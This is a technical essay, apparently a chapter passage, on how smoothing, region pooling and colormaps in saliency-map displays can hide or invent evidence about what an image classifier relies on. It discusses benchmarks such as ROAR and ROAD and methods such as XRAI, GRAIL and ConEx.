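A Grad-CAM display contains smoothing even if nobody chose to smooth it, because software has to enlarge the method's coarse grid. The usual technique, bilinear interpolation, fills the space between the centres of neighbouring cells with gradually changing scores. Suppose one cell scores 8 and the next scores 0. With a 14 by 14 grid on an image 224 pixels wide, their centres are 16 pixels apart, so the displayed scores fall by half a point per pixel, although only the two end values come from the model and Grad-CAM.

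A viewer who saw 196 flat squares would understand how coarse the map was. Interpolation replaces the squares with rounded contours that seem to follow the object, and it hides the size of the grid.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a test called DiFull that can catch this kind of spreading. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and had the network process each one separately, so that the score for one photograph could not depend on the other three. Any attribution outside that photograph's quarter must be wrong. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on the full-size image but slightly worse on the coarser grids deeper in the network. The researchers' explanation was that interpolation, used to enlarge the coarser maps, had carried some attribution across the border into photographs that had no influence on the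 score.

### What the data-processing theorem rules out

Cosmetic operations cannot add information about the model, and Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a formal version of this point. Let $X$ be the image and $A$ the attribution map. Let $Z$ stand for everything on the model's side, meaning the trained network and the attribution method. The processed map is $\tilde A=k(A,U)$, where $k$ is the filter and $U$ is any randomness it uses, unrelated to the rest. Their theorem is:

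$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Z;A\mid X)$ measures, in bits, how much seeing the map reduces a person's uncertainty about the model when they already know the image. The inequality means the processed map can never reduce this uncertainty more than the original did.

For a fixed image, the model affects the processed map only through the original map, so there is a chain $Z\to A\to\tilde A$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the processed map cannot contain more information about the model than the original map does. The same reasoning covers anything calculated from the processed map and the image together, so an operation that also uses the image, such as pooling scores by object, still adds no information about the model.

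The theorem allows the two sides to be equal, and they are equal for the three-pixel average on the strip. Someone who had the ten exact averages and knew the edge rule could recover the original scores by solving ten equations. Information is lost only when software rounds the averages to a limited set of colours or applies a threshold. But a person looking at a heat map doesn't solve equations, so a blur can hide information from them even when that information is still in the map. A blur can also make legible something that was present but hard to read, and the theorem doesn't determine which of these happens.

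### Two benchmarks: ROAR and ROAD

A common way to test whether smoothed maps pick out the pixels that matter is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. The result is ambiguous because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, which could lower accuracy even if the deleted pixels didn't matter.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this problem is. A network that correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, fell to 0.5% accuracy when 90% of the pixels in the photographs were deleted at random. A new network trained on images with the same proportion of pixels randomly deleted reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived.

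Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore works like this:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 50% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method's score.

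Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine maps from noisy copies of the image did far better. VarGrad takes the variance of these maps, and a version of SmoothGrad squares them before averaging. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. The researchers noticed that the two successful methods "appear to remove whole objects", while the others removed more scattered pixels. They could not explain this difference and left it for future work.

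*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that ROAR can leak the answer through the holes left by removed pixels. Suppose a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map leads to a hole exactly where the object was, and the retrained network can read the answer from its position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. To see how much this matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the holes in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

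Their alternative, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the holes hard to find. It fills each one with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. The filled images look natural enough that retraining is unnecessary, which cuts computing time by about 99%. The new filling also made the rankings more consistent. Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels are deleted first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with ROAR's flat colour and 0.61 with retraining on the new filling. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this filling method works only for images.

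### How a blur improves the score

Song and colleagues used a two-pixel example to prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the label is the colour of pixel 1. The model side, $Z$, comes in two types. Type 1 always produces the map (2, 1), which ranks pixel 1 first, and type 2 always produces (1, 2). Anyone who sees the map can tell the type, so the map contains one bit of information about $Z$.

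ROAR removes the higher-scoring pixel. With a type 1 map, that is pixel 1, so the retrained network can only guess and gets 50% accuracy. With a type 2 map, pixel 1 remains and accuracy is 100%. The average over the two types is 75%.

The post-processing step replaces any map $(a_1,a_2)$ with $(a_1+a_2,\ a_1+a_2-\varepsilon)$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$. Both types now produce $(3,\ 3-\varepsilon)$, so a reader can learn nothing about the model from the map. But ROAR now always removes pixel 1, accuracy is always 50%, and the average score has improved.

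The example is artificial because the trick depends on the label always being in the same place. Real photographs have a weaker regularity with a similar effect, because objects are compact and neighbouring pixels are alike. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. If the deleted pixels are scattered, the retrained network can infer most of what is missing from the pixels that remain. This is harder with a solid hole, which may remove a whole feature, such as a bird's head.

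Song and colleagues tested this with two ways of deleting pixels that use no model. They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as randomly scattered pixels or as a single randomly placed rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 0.71 with scattered pixels and 0.28 with the rectangle. Because ROAR counts lower retrained accuracy as better, it would rate the random rectangle a much better explanation, although neither method contains any information about the model.

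They then applied two filters to real attribution maps: a Gaussian blur with a $\sigma$ of one pixel and max-pooling with a window of three. They made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of attribution or baseline map and three deletion rates, and averaged each result over five runs.

| Benchmark | Gaussian blur improved the score | Max-pooling improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
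| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts show the direction of each change but not its size, and some of the differences were small. The 81 comparisons also share datasets and networks, so they are not independent. Still, the direction is very consistent, and the effect remained under ROAD, which has a better way of filling holes. Only the Grad-CAM results were inconclusive. Song and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps, which a small blur changes very little.

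To measure how scattered a set of deleted pixels is, they used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. On the strip, the five highest scores are at pixels 2, 4, 6, 7 and 10, which gives seven boundaries between deleted and kept pixels. After max-pooling, the five highest are at pixels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which gives only three. Among unprocessed maps, total variation accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and deletion rate. This suggests that methods that remove whole objects may do well largely because they remove solid regions, which would answer the question Hooker and colleagues left open. But this is only a correlation, and a method that really does find the object will also tend to produce compact maps. Total variation cannot separate the two explanations.

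### When pixel noise hides a pattern

None of this shows that smoothed maps are worse. There are good reasons to think that some of the speckle in gradient maps has little to do with what the network learned.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine detail in gradient maps to the network's architecture. Many image networks shrink their internal grids by keeping only the highest number in each small window. When software calculates a gradient back through this step, all of it goes to the position that held the highest number and none to its neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The researchers found the same pattern in an untrained network, and much less of it in a network that averaged each window instead. When they used gradients to predict how a small change to the image would change a network's output, gradients with the fine detail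 filtered out did almost as well as the originals and much better than shuffled or random ones.

Their method, FORGrad, filters fine detail out of the gradient, with a separate cut-off for each network and attribution method. They scored the results by adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance, deleting them from the full image in the same order, and comparing the network's confidence in the two cases, where a higher score is better. On a standard network, ResNet50, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Filtering the finished map, which is the cosmetic version, gave 0.28, 0.26 and 0.32, so it matched FORGrad for plain gradients but captured only part of the gain for the other two. On another network, ConvNeXt, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

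Muzellec and colleagues also checked whether their measure favours blurry maps. They scored 1,000 random blobs and 1,000 random maps with the same pixels scattered about. The blobs scored −0.018 and the scattered pixels 0.041, compared with 0.189 for a plain gradient map, so blur alone did not raise the score. This makes their result harder to dismiss than an improvement under ROAR. However, their measure does not retrain the network, so it is open to Hooker and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar images. A second measure in the same study had the opposite bias to ROAR, giving scattered random pixels 0.31 and blobs only 0.14.

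Rao and colleagues found that blurring finished maps can improve them. They made grids of four photographs from different classes, this time passing the whole grid through the network, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the chosen class, which would be 25% by chance. Raw maps from Integrated Gradients, and from a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, had positive scores almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it. On VGG11, an older network, a Gaussian blur improved both methods' maps considerably, and wider kernels worked better. With the widest kernel, 257 pixels across on a grid 448 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients did better than Grad-CAM.

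Suppose, for example, that the scores alternate between 5 and −4 on a dog and between 4.5 and −4.5 on the background. The raw map looks like the same static everywhere. Averaging any two adjacent pixels gives 0.5 on the dog and 0 on the background, so the dog becomes visible.

Rao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something similar in real networks. For the kind of network they used, the simpler method's scores sum exactly to the output, apart from some constant terms. If each part of the network responds mainly to a limited area of the image, summing the scores within an area of that size gives that area's contribution to the output. A Gaussian blur does roughly this. The scores of single pixels may then mean little even when the regional sums are accurate.

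The benefit depended on the network. In networks with batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the numbers passing from layer to layer, blurring did not consistently help the simpler method. The researchers think recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions. On DiFull, where they knew which photographs could not affect the output, blurring made the maps slightly worse because attribution leaked across the borders between photographs.

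Their longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), compares blurred Integrated Gradients maps with Grad-CAM maps. On the VGG19 network, the correlation between the two methods' localisation scores rose from 0.30 without blurring to 0.78 with a 129-pixel kernel, then fell to 0.72 with a 257-pixel one. Agreement with Grad-CAM is weak support for blurring, because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and enlarged, and Grad-CAM did poorly on DiFull.

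### What would decide between the two readings

Smoothing can be read as uncovering a pattern that the model uses, or as producing compact shapes that suit both human viewers and benchmarks. The strip suggests that the disagreement is partly about what the map should measure. Suppose the model adds up its evidence. Resetting pixel 10 to its baseline lowers the output by 5, and resetting pixel 7 lowers it by only 2, so a peak at pixel 7 looks like a mistake. But resetting pixels 6 to 8 together lowers the output by 6, more than resetting any other three adjacent pixels. The smoothed map therefore correctly shows which neighbourhood matters most, but it doesn't tell an overseer whether the model depends on a tiny tag.

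The grid experiments are therefore limited as evidence for oversight, because they measure only whether attribution is on the right photograph. Moving attribution from a tag to an object within the same photograph would not change the result, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot check anything inside a grid cell. Each photograph is 224 pixels wide, narrower than the best-performing kernel. With that kernel, an isolated tag 16 pixels square would keep only about 1% of its original score, while an object filling the photograph would keep more than four-fifths at its centre, so the tag would be almost invisible even if its original scores were ten times as strong as the object's.

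A more decisive experiment would compare a normal model with a model known to use a shortcut, like the one Adebayo and colleagues trained on tagged hand X-rays. Smoothing has revealed something about the model if it makes the two easier to tell apart from their maps, but it has hidden the difference if both maps become equally tidy. The experiment should include shortcuts of several sizes, because a kernel that brings out a diffuse scanner texture may erase a small token.

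Researchers also need to control for compactness. They could move each smoothed map's highlighted region to a random place in the image, keeping its shape and size, and compare the scores. If the original position scores no better than the random one, the improvement came from the shape. As a second check, they could run the same filter on maps from an untrained network. For a single display, an overseer can reset the region that smoothing added or removed and run the model again.

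### Choosing and reporting a kernel

The kernel's width should depend on what the overseer needs to see. An overseer worried about a token 16 pixels wide needs a kernel narrower than that. For seeing which organ or object the model used, Rao and colleagues' argument supports a kernel about as wide as the image area that the network responds to locally. No single width serves both purposes, so a developer who needs to address both should provide two maps.

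Developers should fix the kernel width before looking at the images they intend to show, because choosing whichever width looks best is tuning for plausibility. Muzellec and colleagues avoided this by choosing their cut-offs on a separate set of 1,280 images. The best cut-off in their study differed between measures, so a good score on one measure isn't enough to justify a width. When an overseer is comparing models, every map needs the same kernel, even if each model's maps would look better with a different one.

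Software should filter the map before it drops the signs, clips the peaks or hides weak scores. If it takes the absolute values of the strip's scores before the three-pixel average and uses zeros beyond the edge, pixel 5 gets (3 + 2 + 4)/3 = 3 and becomes the brightest pixel on the strip, although its own score was negative.

A caption can give the necessary details in one sentence: the type of filter, its width in pixels and as a share of the image, how it handles the edges, and when it was applied relative to other processing steps. The share is useful because a $\sigma$ of one pixel covers 3% of the width of a CIFAR-10 photograph but less than half a percent of an image 224 pixels wide. For Grad-CAM and similar methods, the caption should also give the size of the original grid, and an option to turn off interpolation would let viewers see its cells. Song and colleagues recommend reporting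 total variation alongside any ROAR score. The unsmoothed map should appear next to the smoothed one, with a note of any peak that smoothing has created, moved or removed.

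## Assigning scores to objects, regions and concepts

Unlike a blur, region redistribution follows outlines in the image. It pools the scores inside each object, organ or patch of colour and shows the pooled score across that whole region. This removes the speckle and gives the map the same shapes as the image.

### Segmenting, pooling and spreading

The procedure has three steps:

1. A program called a segmenter divides the image into regions.
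2. Software combines the scores in each region into one number, usually their sum, mean or maximum.
3. It gives that number to every pixel in the region.

If the software uses the mean, each pixel $i$ in a region $R$ gets the score:

$$a_i'=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R}a_j$$

Suppose a segmenter divides the ten-pixel strip into the background on the left, the object, and the background on the right, which includes the tag.

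| Pooling rule | Pixels 1–3 | Pixels 4–7 (object) | Pixels 8–10 (with the tag) | Brightest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 7 | 5 | Object |
| Mean | 0.33 | 1.75 | 1.67 | Object, barely |
| Maximum | 1 | 4 | 5 | The tag's region |

An overseer could therefore conclude that the model relies mainly on the object, on the object and the tag about equally, or mainly on the tag, depending on the pooling rule. The sum is biased towards large regions, because many faint scores can add up. The maximum lets one noisy pixel set a whole region's score, and the mean dilutes a small feature in a large region. Only the mean preserves the map's total of 13. If every pixel shows its region's sum, the total rises to 3 × 1 + 4 × 7 + 3 × 5 = 46.

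Region boundaries affect the scores as much as the rule does. A segmenter that looks only for objects may leave everything else as a single background region. On the strip, that region would have six pixels, a sum of 6 and a mean of 1.0, compared with a mean of 1.75 for the object. The tag would no longer be visible, because pixel 10 would look the same as the empty pixels around it. If the segmenter gives the tag its own region, the tag's mean is 5, almost three times the object's.

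Segmenters divide images in different ways. Superpixel algorithms such as SLIC group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small patches. Segment Anything, a general-purpose model from Meta, takes a hint such as a point or a box and returns the outline of the object there. Meta trained it on more than a billion outlines.

### Methods that query the model region by region

Some methods use the regions to run new experiments on the model, so they are not cosmetic. A well-known example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many copies of the image, hides a random selection of regions in each copy behind a plain colour, and records the model's output. It then looks for the weights $w_i$ that best predict those outputs from the list of visible regions:

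$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(x_z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $x_z$ is the altered copy of the image, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies with few hidden regions. The weight $w_i$ is region $i$'s score.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to share out the output. Software adds the regions to a blank image one at a time and notes how much each one raises the output $\nu$. A region's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the $n$ regions in the set $N$:

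$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big]$$

If the model behind the strip adds up its evidence, LIME and Shapley values both give the three regions 1, 7 and 5, the same as pooling by sum. The results can differ when regions interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the object or the tag is present, and 0 otherwise. Whichever region is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. A gradient map could give both regions zero because the output is already at its maximum, and no pooling rule could then recover their contributions.

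Computing exact Shapley values for 50 regions requires testing more than a quadrillion combinations. Owen values reduce the computation by sharing credit among a few large groups first, and then within each group. In an example from *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), arranging 50 regions in a three-level hierarchy cuts the number of model runs to 4,096. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy by merging neighbouring areas of similar colour, then uses the available model runs to split the regions with the highest scores. Further model runs can therefore refine a poor outline, whereas LIME keeps the segments it started with.

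This limitation can hide a shortcut. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types, using a collection where identification codes on the pages are a known shortcut. LIME explanations based on superpixels often obscured the network's use of the codes. Explanations based on boxes around the printed text revealed it, probably because each code gets its own box, while superpixels can split a code or merge it with the surrounding paper.

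Telnoff and colleagues also revealed each document region by region, in LIME's order of importance, and measured how confident the network became. The score was 0.764 for text boxes, 0.374 for SLIC and 0.080 for Quickshift, another superpixel algorithm. When they repeated LIME with new random copies, the rankings of the regions had an average correlation of 0.93 for text boxes and 0.43 for Quickshift. A plain grid of 16 rectangles was the most consistent, at 0.975, although it doesn't depend on what is on the page. Having fewer regions probably helps, since LIME then has fewer weights to estimate. When the researchers filled the space around the text boxes with increasingly fine grids, consistency fell from 0.875 to 0.615.

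*LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that one superpixel can contain several different objects, and recommends having a subject expert help choose the segments. For oversight, the expert should also consider likely shortcuts, because one who outlines only the organs on an X-ray may leave a hospital tag in the background. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the segmenter. They compared these areas with ones a person had marked, which tests plausibility but cannot show which segmenter best reflects the model.

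Even well-chosen regions can give misleading results, because the software has to replace the regions it hides with something. In *LCE* (2024), which explains networks that read ultrasound scans, benign tumours look much like the black patches that the software uses to hide regions, and the network classified an entirely black image as benign with 96% probability. Hiding a region, which is supposed to remove evidence, may therefore add evidence of a benign tumour.

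### Methods that repaint a finished map

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, introduced a method of the same name that starts with an Integrated Gradients map. It runs a segmenter on the photograph six times, with settings from fine to coarse, which produces many overlapping regions. Starting with an empty picture, it repeatedly adds the region $s$ with the most attribution per newly covered pixel:

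$$g_s=\frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i$$

$A$ is the attribution map and $M$ is the area covered so far. The method ranks regions by the order in which it adds them to $M$. It uses the model only to compute $A$, so its region step is cosmetic. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) applies the same region step to maps from several other attribution methods, which shows how separate the step is from the computation of $A$.

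XRAI's settings make very small shortcuts hard to find. It ignores segments of fewer than 20 pixels, so a token four pixels square cannot have its own region. It also extends every remaining segment by five pixels to include the edges of objects. A token ten pixels square therefore grows to roughly 20 pixels square, and if the surrounding pixels score zero, its average score falls to about a quarter of its original value.

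Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI by blurring a photograph, sharpening its highest-ranked areas first, and measuring how quickly the network regained confidence in its original label. On a ResNet50 network, XRAI scored 0.749, the Integrated Gradients map it was built on scored 0.575, and Grad-CAM scored 0.760. XRAI also located objects better than the Integrated Gradients map, scoring 0.836 compared with 0.729.

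Part of this improvement may be real because, as with blurring, sums of pixel scores can be accurate even when the individual scores are not. In a toy network with two pixels, where changing either would sharply lower the output, Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, but their combined score was always right. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had a mix of positive and negative pixel scores for "cat", but the scores summed to a positive number on the cat and a negative one on the dog.

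Compact shapes may also raise the score by themselves, as they can under ROAR. The study compared XRAI with randomly chosen pixels but not with the same segments in random order, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the shapes.

*SAM-Sode* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses Segment Anything to clean up Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM maps for a network that detects bacteria, without running the network again. Segment Anything takes each highlighted point as a hint and returns an outline. The method then scores how well the outline fits the human-annotated box and how strongly the area inside it contrasts with its surroundings, and deletes the point if either score is too low.

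In one example from Tan and colleagues, a Grad-CAM map is bright in the corner of the box around a bacterium, and their method removes the bright patch completely. They call the patch a false signal. They may be right, because it could come from enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse grid, but they did not test this by hiding the corner and running the detector again. If the detector was responding to the circuitry behind the bacteria, the method deleted the evidence of that. They describe the cleaned maps as closer to the intuition of human experts, which is a claim about plausibility, although the paper's title promises faithful explanations.

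A method can use Segment Anything without being cosmetic. *LCE* also uses it to outline parts of a scan, but then calculates Shapley values by hiding those parts and running the network.

### GRAIL

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides signals that change over time into regions. Cardiologists read a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram as a series of named waves, including a sharp spike called the QRS complex, and GRAIL treats each wave as a region. It hides a region by generating a realistic replacement for that part of the signal, and calculates Owen values from the model's responses. A separate step spreads each region's score over the individual moments within it.

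The researchers compared six ways of spreading the scores, from perfectly even to sharply peaked. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the ranking of the regions and how much the model's output changed when each region was replaced. On synthetic signals, all six had a faithfulness of 0.620 with the correct regions supplied and 0.582 with automatically detected ones. Localisation varied, however. With the correct regions supplied, the score for matching the annotated area ranged from 0.523 to 0.634, and the share of peaks that landed inside it ranged from 0.525 to 0.600. A further option that changes the order of the regions reduced faithfulness from 0.620 to 0.561 with the correct regions and from 0.582 to 0.534 with detected ones.

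The identical faithfulness scores do not show that spreading is harmless. Menadjiev and colleagues explain that the scores are guaranteed to match, because their measure uses only each region's total, which spreading never changes. An overseer therefore can't use the score to check the detail inside a region. On the strip, a display could show the 5 points in the right-hand region as 0, 0, 5, as 1.67 on each pixel, or as 5, 0, 0. All three would get the same faithfulness score, although the last one highlights the wrong pixel.

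When the researchers supplied the correct regions, spreading scores evenly matched the annotated area best. They point out that this was inevitable, because the region and the annotation were then the same. With automatically detected regions, a more peaked pattern did better. A high overlap score may therefore mean only that the segmenter and the annotator produced the same outline.

Another of their experiments shows that a list of regions can hide how much a model relies on an input the list leaves out. They studied a network that detects thickened heart muscle from an ECG and the patient's age and sex. When only parts of the heartbeat could receive a score, the QRS complex, which cardiologists would expect to matter most, ranked first in 57.5% of 40 cases. When the same network was analyzed with age and sex also eligible for scores, the QRS complex ranked first in 32.5% of cases and age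 in 62.5%.

GRAIL's results also show how much a faithfulness score depends on what replaces a hidden region. In the main comparison on synthetic signals, GRAIL scored 0.872 when the test used realistic replacements, as GRAIL itself does, and −0.184 when the test used cruder ones. Integrated Gradients showed the opposite pattern, scoring −0.288 with realistic replacements and 0.568 with cruder ones. GRAIL's two scores were closer on real ECGs, at 0.828 and 0.374. An overseer should therefore check how a method hid each region, as well as whether it used the model.

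### ConEx

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, give scores to concepts that people can name, such as "yellow beak". The method works like this:

1. A language model lists visual features of each class, and a version of Segment Anything that accepts text descriptions outlines them in photographs.
2. ConEx keeps a feature only if it appears in at least 15% of the class's photographs and passes a 20% threshold for overlap with the object.
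3. It compares the network's internal activity on 100 examples of the feature with its activity on 100 examples of other features. The difference lets it map where the network responds to that feature in a new image.
4. It multiplies this concept map by an attribution map.
5. It hides the area where the concept map is strongest, runs the network again, and weights the result by the relative fall in the predicted probability:

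$$w_k=\frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus k)}{p(x)}$$

The final display adds up the weighted maps for all the concepts. ConEx is not cosmetic, because the weights come from new queries, but it tests only the concepts on its list. The second step removes features that lie away from the object, so the list would probably leave out the snow behind a husky. It would probably also leave out a hospital tag, because a language model describing a disease is unlikely to mention one.

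Suppose the only concept on the strip covers pixels 4 to 7, and the model's response to the tag does not resemble that concept. Hiding the concept lowers the output from 13 to 6, which gives it a weight of 7/13. The concept map is zero at pixel 10, so multiplying the tag's score of 5 by it gives zero. The display accurately shows how much the object matters but leaves the tag blank.

Some of Elisha and colleagues' tests measure the model. They added and deleted pixels in order of importance. On ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion (higher is better) and 8.5 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. They also used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose parts, such as beaks and wings, can be removed one at a time. ConEx's part scores matched the effect of removing each part slightly better than the next-best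 method's (0.64 compared with 0.61). However, the researchers gave ConEx the benchmark's five body parts as its concepts, so this test does not show whether it can find the right concepts by itself.

Other tests measure agreement with people. ConEx's maps scored 0.76 for overlap with human outlines of objects, compared with 0.58 for Grad-CAM, and 58 participants found its concepts easier to identify than those of two rival methods. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that good overlap does not guarantee a better explanation.

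None of these tests used a network with a known shortcut outside the object, yet the researchers take the insertion and deletion results as confirmation that ConEx is "effective at excluding spurious correlations". This should worry an overseer, because a shortcut removed from the explanation is still in the network.

### Borrowed object boundaries

The main objection to region redistribution is that the outlines come from people's idea of an object, or from edges in the photograph, and the model may not use either. A segmenter that works only from the photograph would draw the same outline of a dog for a trained network and an untrained one, and only the colour inside the outline depends on the scores. Yet a crisp outline makes it look as if the network picked out the dog as a person would.

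A shortcut on the object itself is especially easy to miss. Averaging gives each of the object's four pixels a score of 1.75, and it would do the same if all 7 points came from a watermark at pixel 6. If a heart-screening network relies on a pacemaker and the software pools its scores over the chest, the display highlights the whole chest and the network appears to rely on the anatomy. Later processing cannot undo this, because pooling has discarded the differences between pixels.

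*Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop paper by Somani and Prasad, argues against treating attribution maps as segmentations. It discusses the use of these heat maps as easily obtained training labels for programs that outline objects. A classifier may recognise a cat by its face alone, so a faithful map highlights only the face, whereas a segmentation has to cover the whole cat. The paper argues that forcing the map to cover the whole object makes it less faithful.

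In their experiments with a standard set of photographs, Grad-CAM maps covered only 50–60% of the objects that Segment Anything 2 outlined. But when the researchers combined maps from several methods and gave them to the same program as hints, its outlines scored 78.4% for overlap with the correct ones, close to the 79.4% of a system trained on full human annotations. They attribute this mostly to the program's ability to correct and extend incomplete hints. The same ability makes the program risky for displays, because it can turn evidence that a network used an animal's face into a picture of the whole animal.

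Somani and Prasad also suggest using segmentation quality to diagnose problems with explanations. This is less useful to an overseer because, as they note, poor overlap can mean either that the explanation is flawed or that it has correctly revealed a bias in the model.

Defenders of region maps reply that people reason in terms of objects and can't read speckled maps. Menadjiev and colleagues point out that a cardiologist learns little from hearing that "sample 137 was important". People also tend to prefer maps that cover the object, as 20 participants did in Rashid and colleagues' study. And human-drawn boundaries sometimes match what a model uses well. On real ECGs, GRAIL's faithfulness score was 0.828 with the waves that cardiologists had marked and 0.496 with automatically detected regions, although the scores are not strictly comparable because they are based on rankings of different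 regions.

The reply is right about readability, but a display can name objects without painting them in a uniform colour. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) lists each segment's name, size, position, and mean and total attribution in a table. For the strip, such a table could list 7 points on four pixels for the object and 5 points on one pixel for the tag. The pixel map could appear beside it to show where in each region the scores fall. The table still depends on the segmenter, and if the segmenter doesn't separate the tag from the background, the tag gets no row and stays hidden. The method also averages the signed scores in each segment before taking the absolute value, so strong evidence for and against a label can cancel out and leave a score near zero.

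An overseer who has only a region map can hide parts of a region separately to check whether the model's evidence is spread across the whole region. The strip's object is displayed uniformly, which suggests that its left and right halves each contribute 3.5 points. But if the model adds up its evidence, hiding the left half (pixels 4 and 5) lowers the output by 1, and hiding the right half (pixels 6 and 7) lowers it by 6.

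## Choosing colours and overlays

Once the scores are final, software turns each one into a colour. Many popular colormaps make equal differences between scores look unequal, so a viewer can see edges and peaks that aren't in the scores, or miss real ones.

### How equal steps become unequal

Colour scientists describe a colour with three coordinates: $L$ for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), $a$ for its position between green and red, and $b$ for its position between blue and yellow. If two colours differ by $\Delta L$, $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ in these coordinates, the visible difference between them is roughly the distance:

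$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L)^2+(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2}$$

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, treat a colormap as a path through this space, following earlier work by Bujack and colleagues. If $t$ is the position along the colormap, from 0 to 1, the path's speed is the visible change per unit of data:

$$v_i=\frac{\Delta E(t_i,t_{i-1})}{t_i-t_{i-1}}$$

Viewers can tell many values apart when a colormap has a high average speed, which is how much the perceived colour changes for each step in value. When the speed is constant, equal steps in value look equal, and colour scientists call the colormap perceptually uniform.

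A rainbow colormap is far from uniform. Suppose the software sets the negative score to zero, then colours the ten-pixel strip using a rainbow colormap that runs through pure blue, cyan, green, yellow and red at equal intervals.

| Score | Colour | Lightness | Visible step from the colour above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 32 | – |
| 1.25 | Cyan | 91 | 169 |
| 2.5 | Green | 88 | 105 |
| 3.75 | Yellow | 97 | 66 |
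| 5 | Red | 53 | 114 |

The distance formula is only approximate for differences this large, but the steps are clearly unequal. Moving from green to yellow changes the colour less than half as much as moving from blue to cyan, although the score rises by 1.25 both times.

Lightness also rises, levels off and falls again. In a black-and-white print that preserves lightness, the tag at pixel 10 would have a lightness of 53, darker than any other pixel with a positive score. Pixel 2, a background pixel that scores only 1, would have a lightness of 76. A reader who took brighter to mean stronger would rank the tag below pixel 2.

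Borland and Taylor (2007), in *Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful*, argue that rainbow colormaps confuse viewers, obscure data and mislead. The colormaps confuse viewers because their colours have no natural order. People asked to arrange grey paint chips consistently order them by lightness, but they arrange red, green, yellow and blue chips in different ways, some alphabetically. Rainbow colormaps obscure data because the eye needs differences in lightness to see fine detail, and long stretches of a rainbow have nearly constant lightness. They mislead because the colour seems to jump between hues, and viewers take the jump for a sharp change in the data.

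False edges are a particular problem for Grad-CAM. Enlarging its coarse grid produces scores that change gradually, and a rainbow colormap shows these as rings of red, yellow, green and blue. The border of the red area can look like the outline of something the network detected, but it only marks the score at which the colormap changes from red to yellow.

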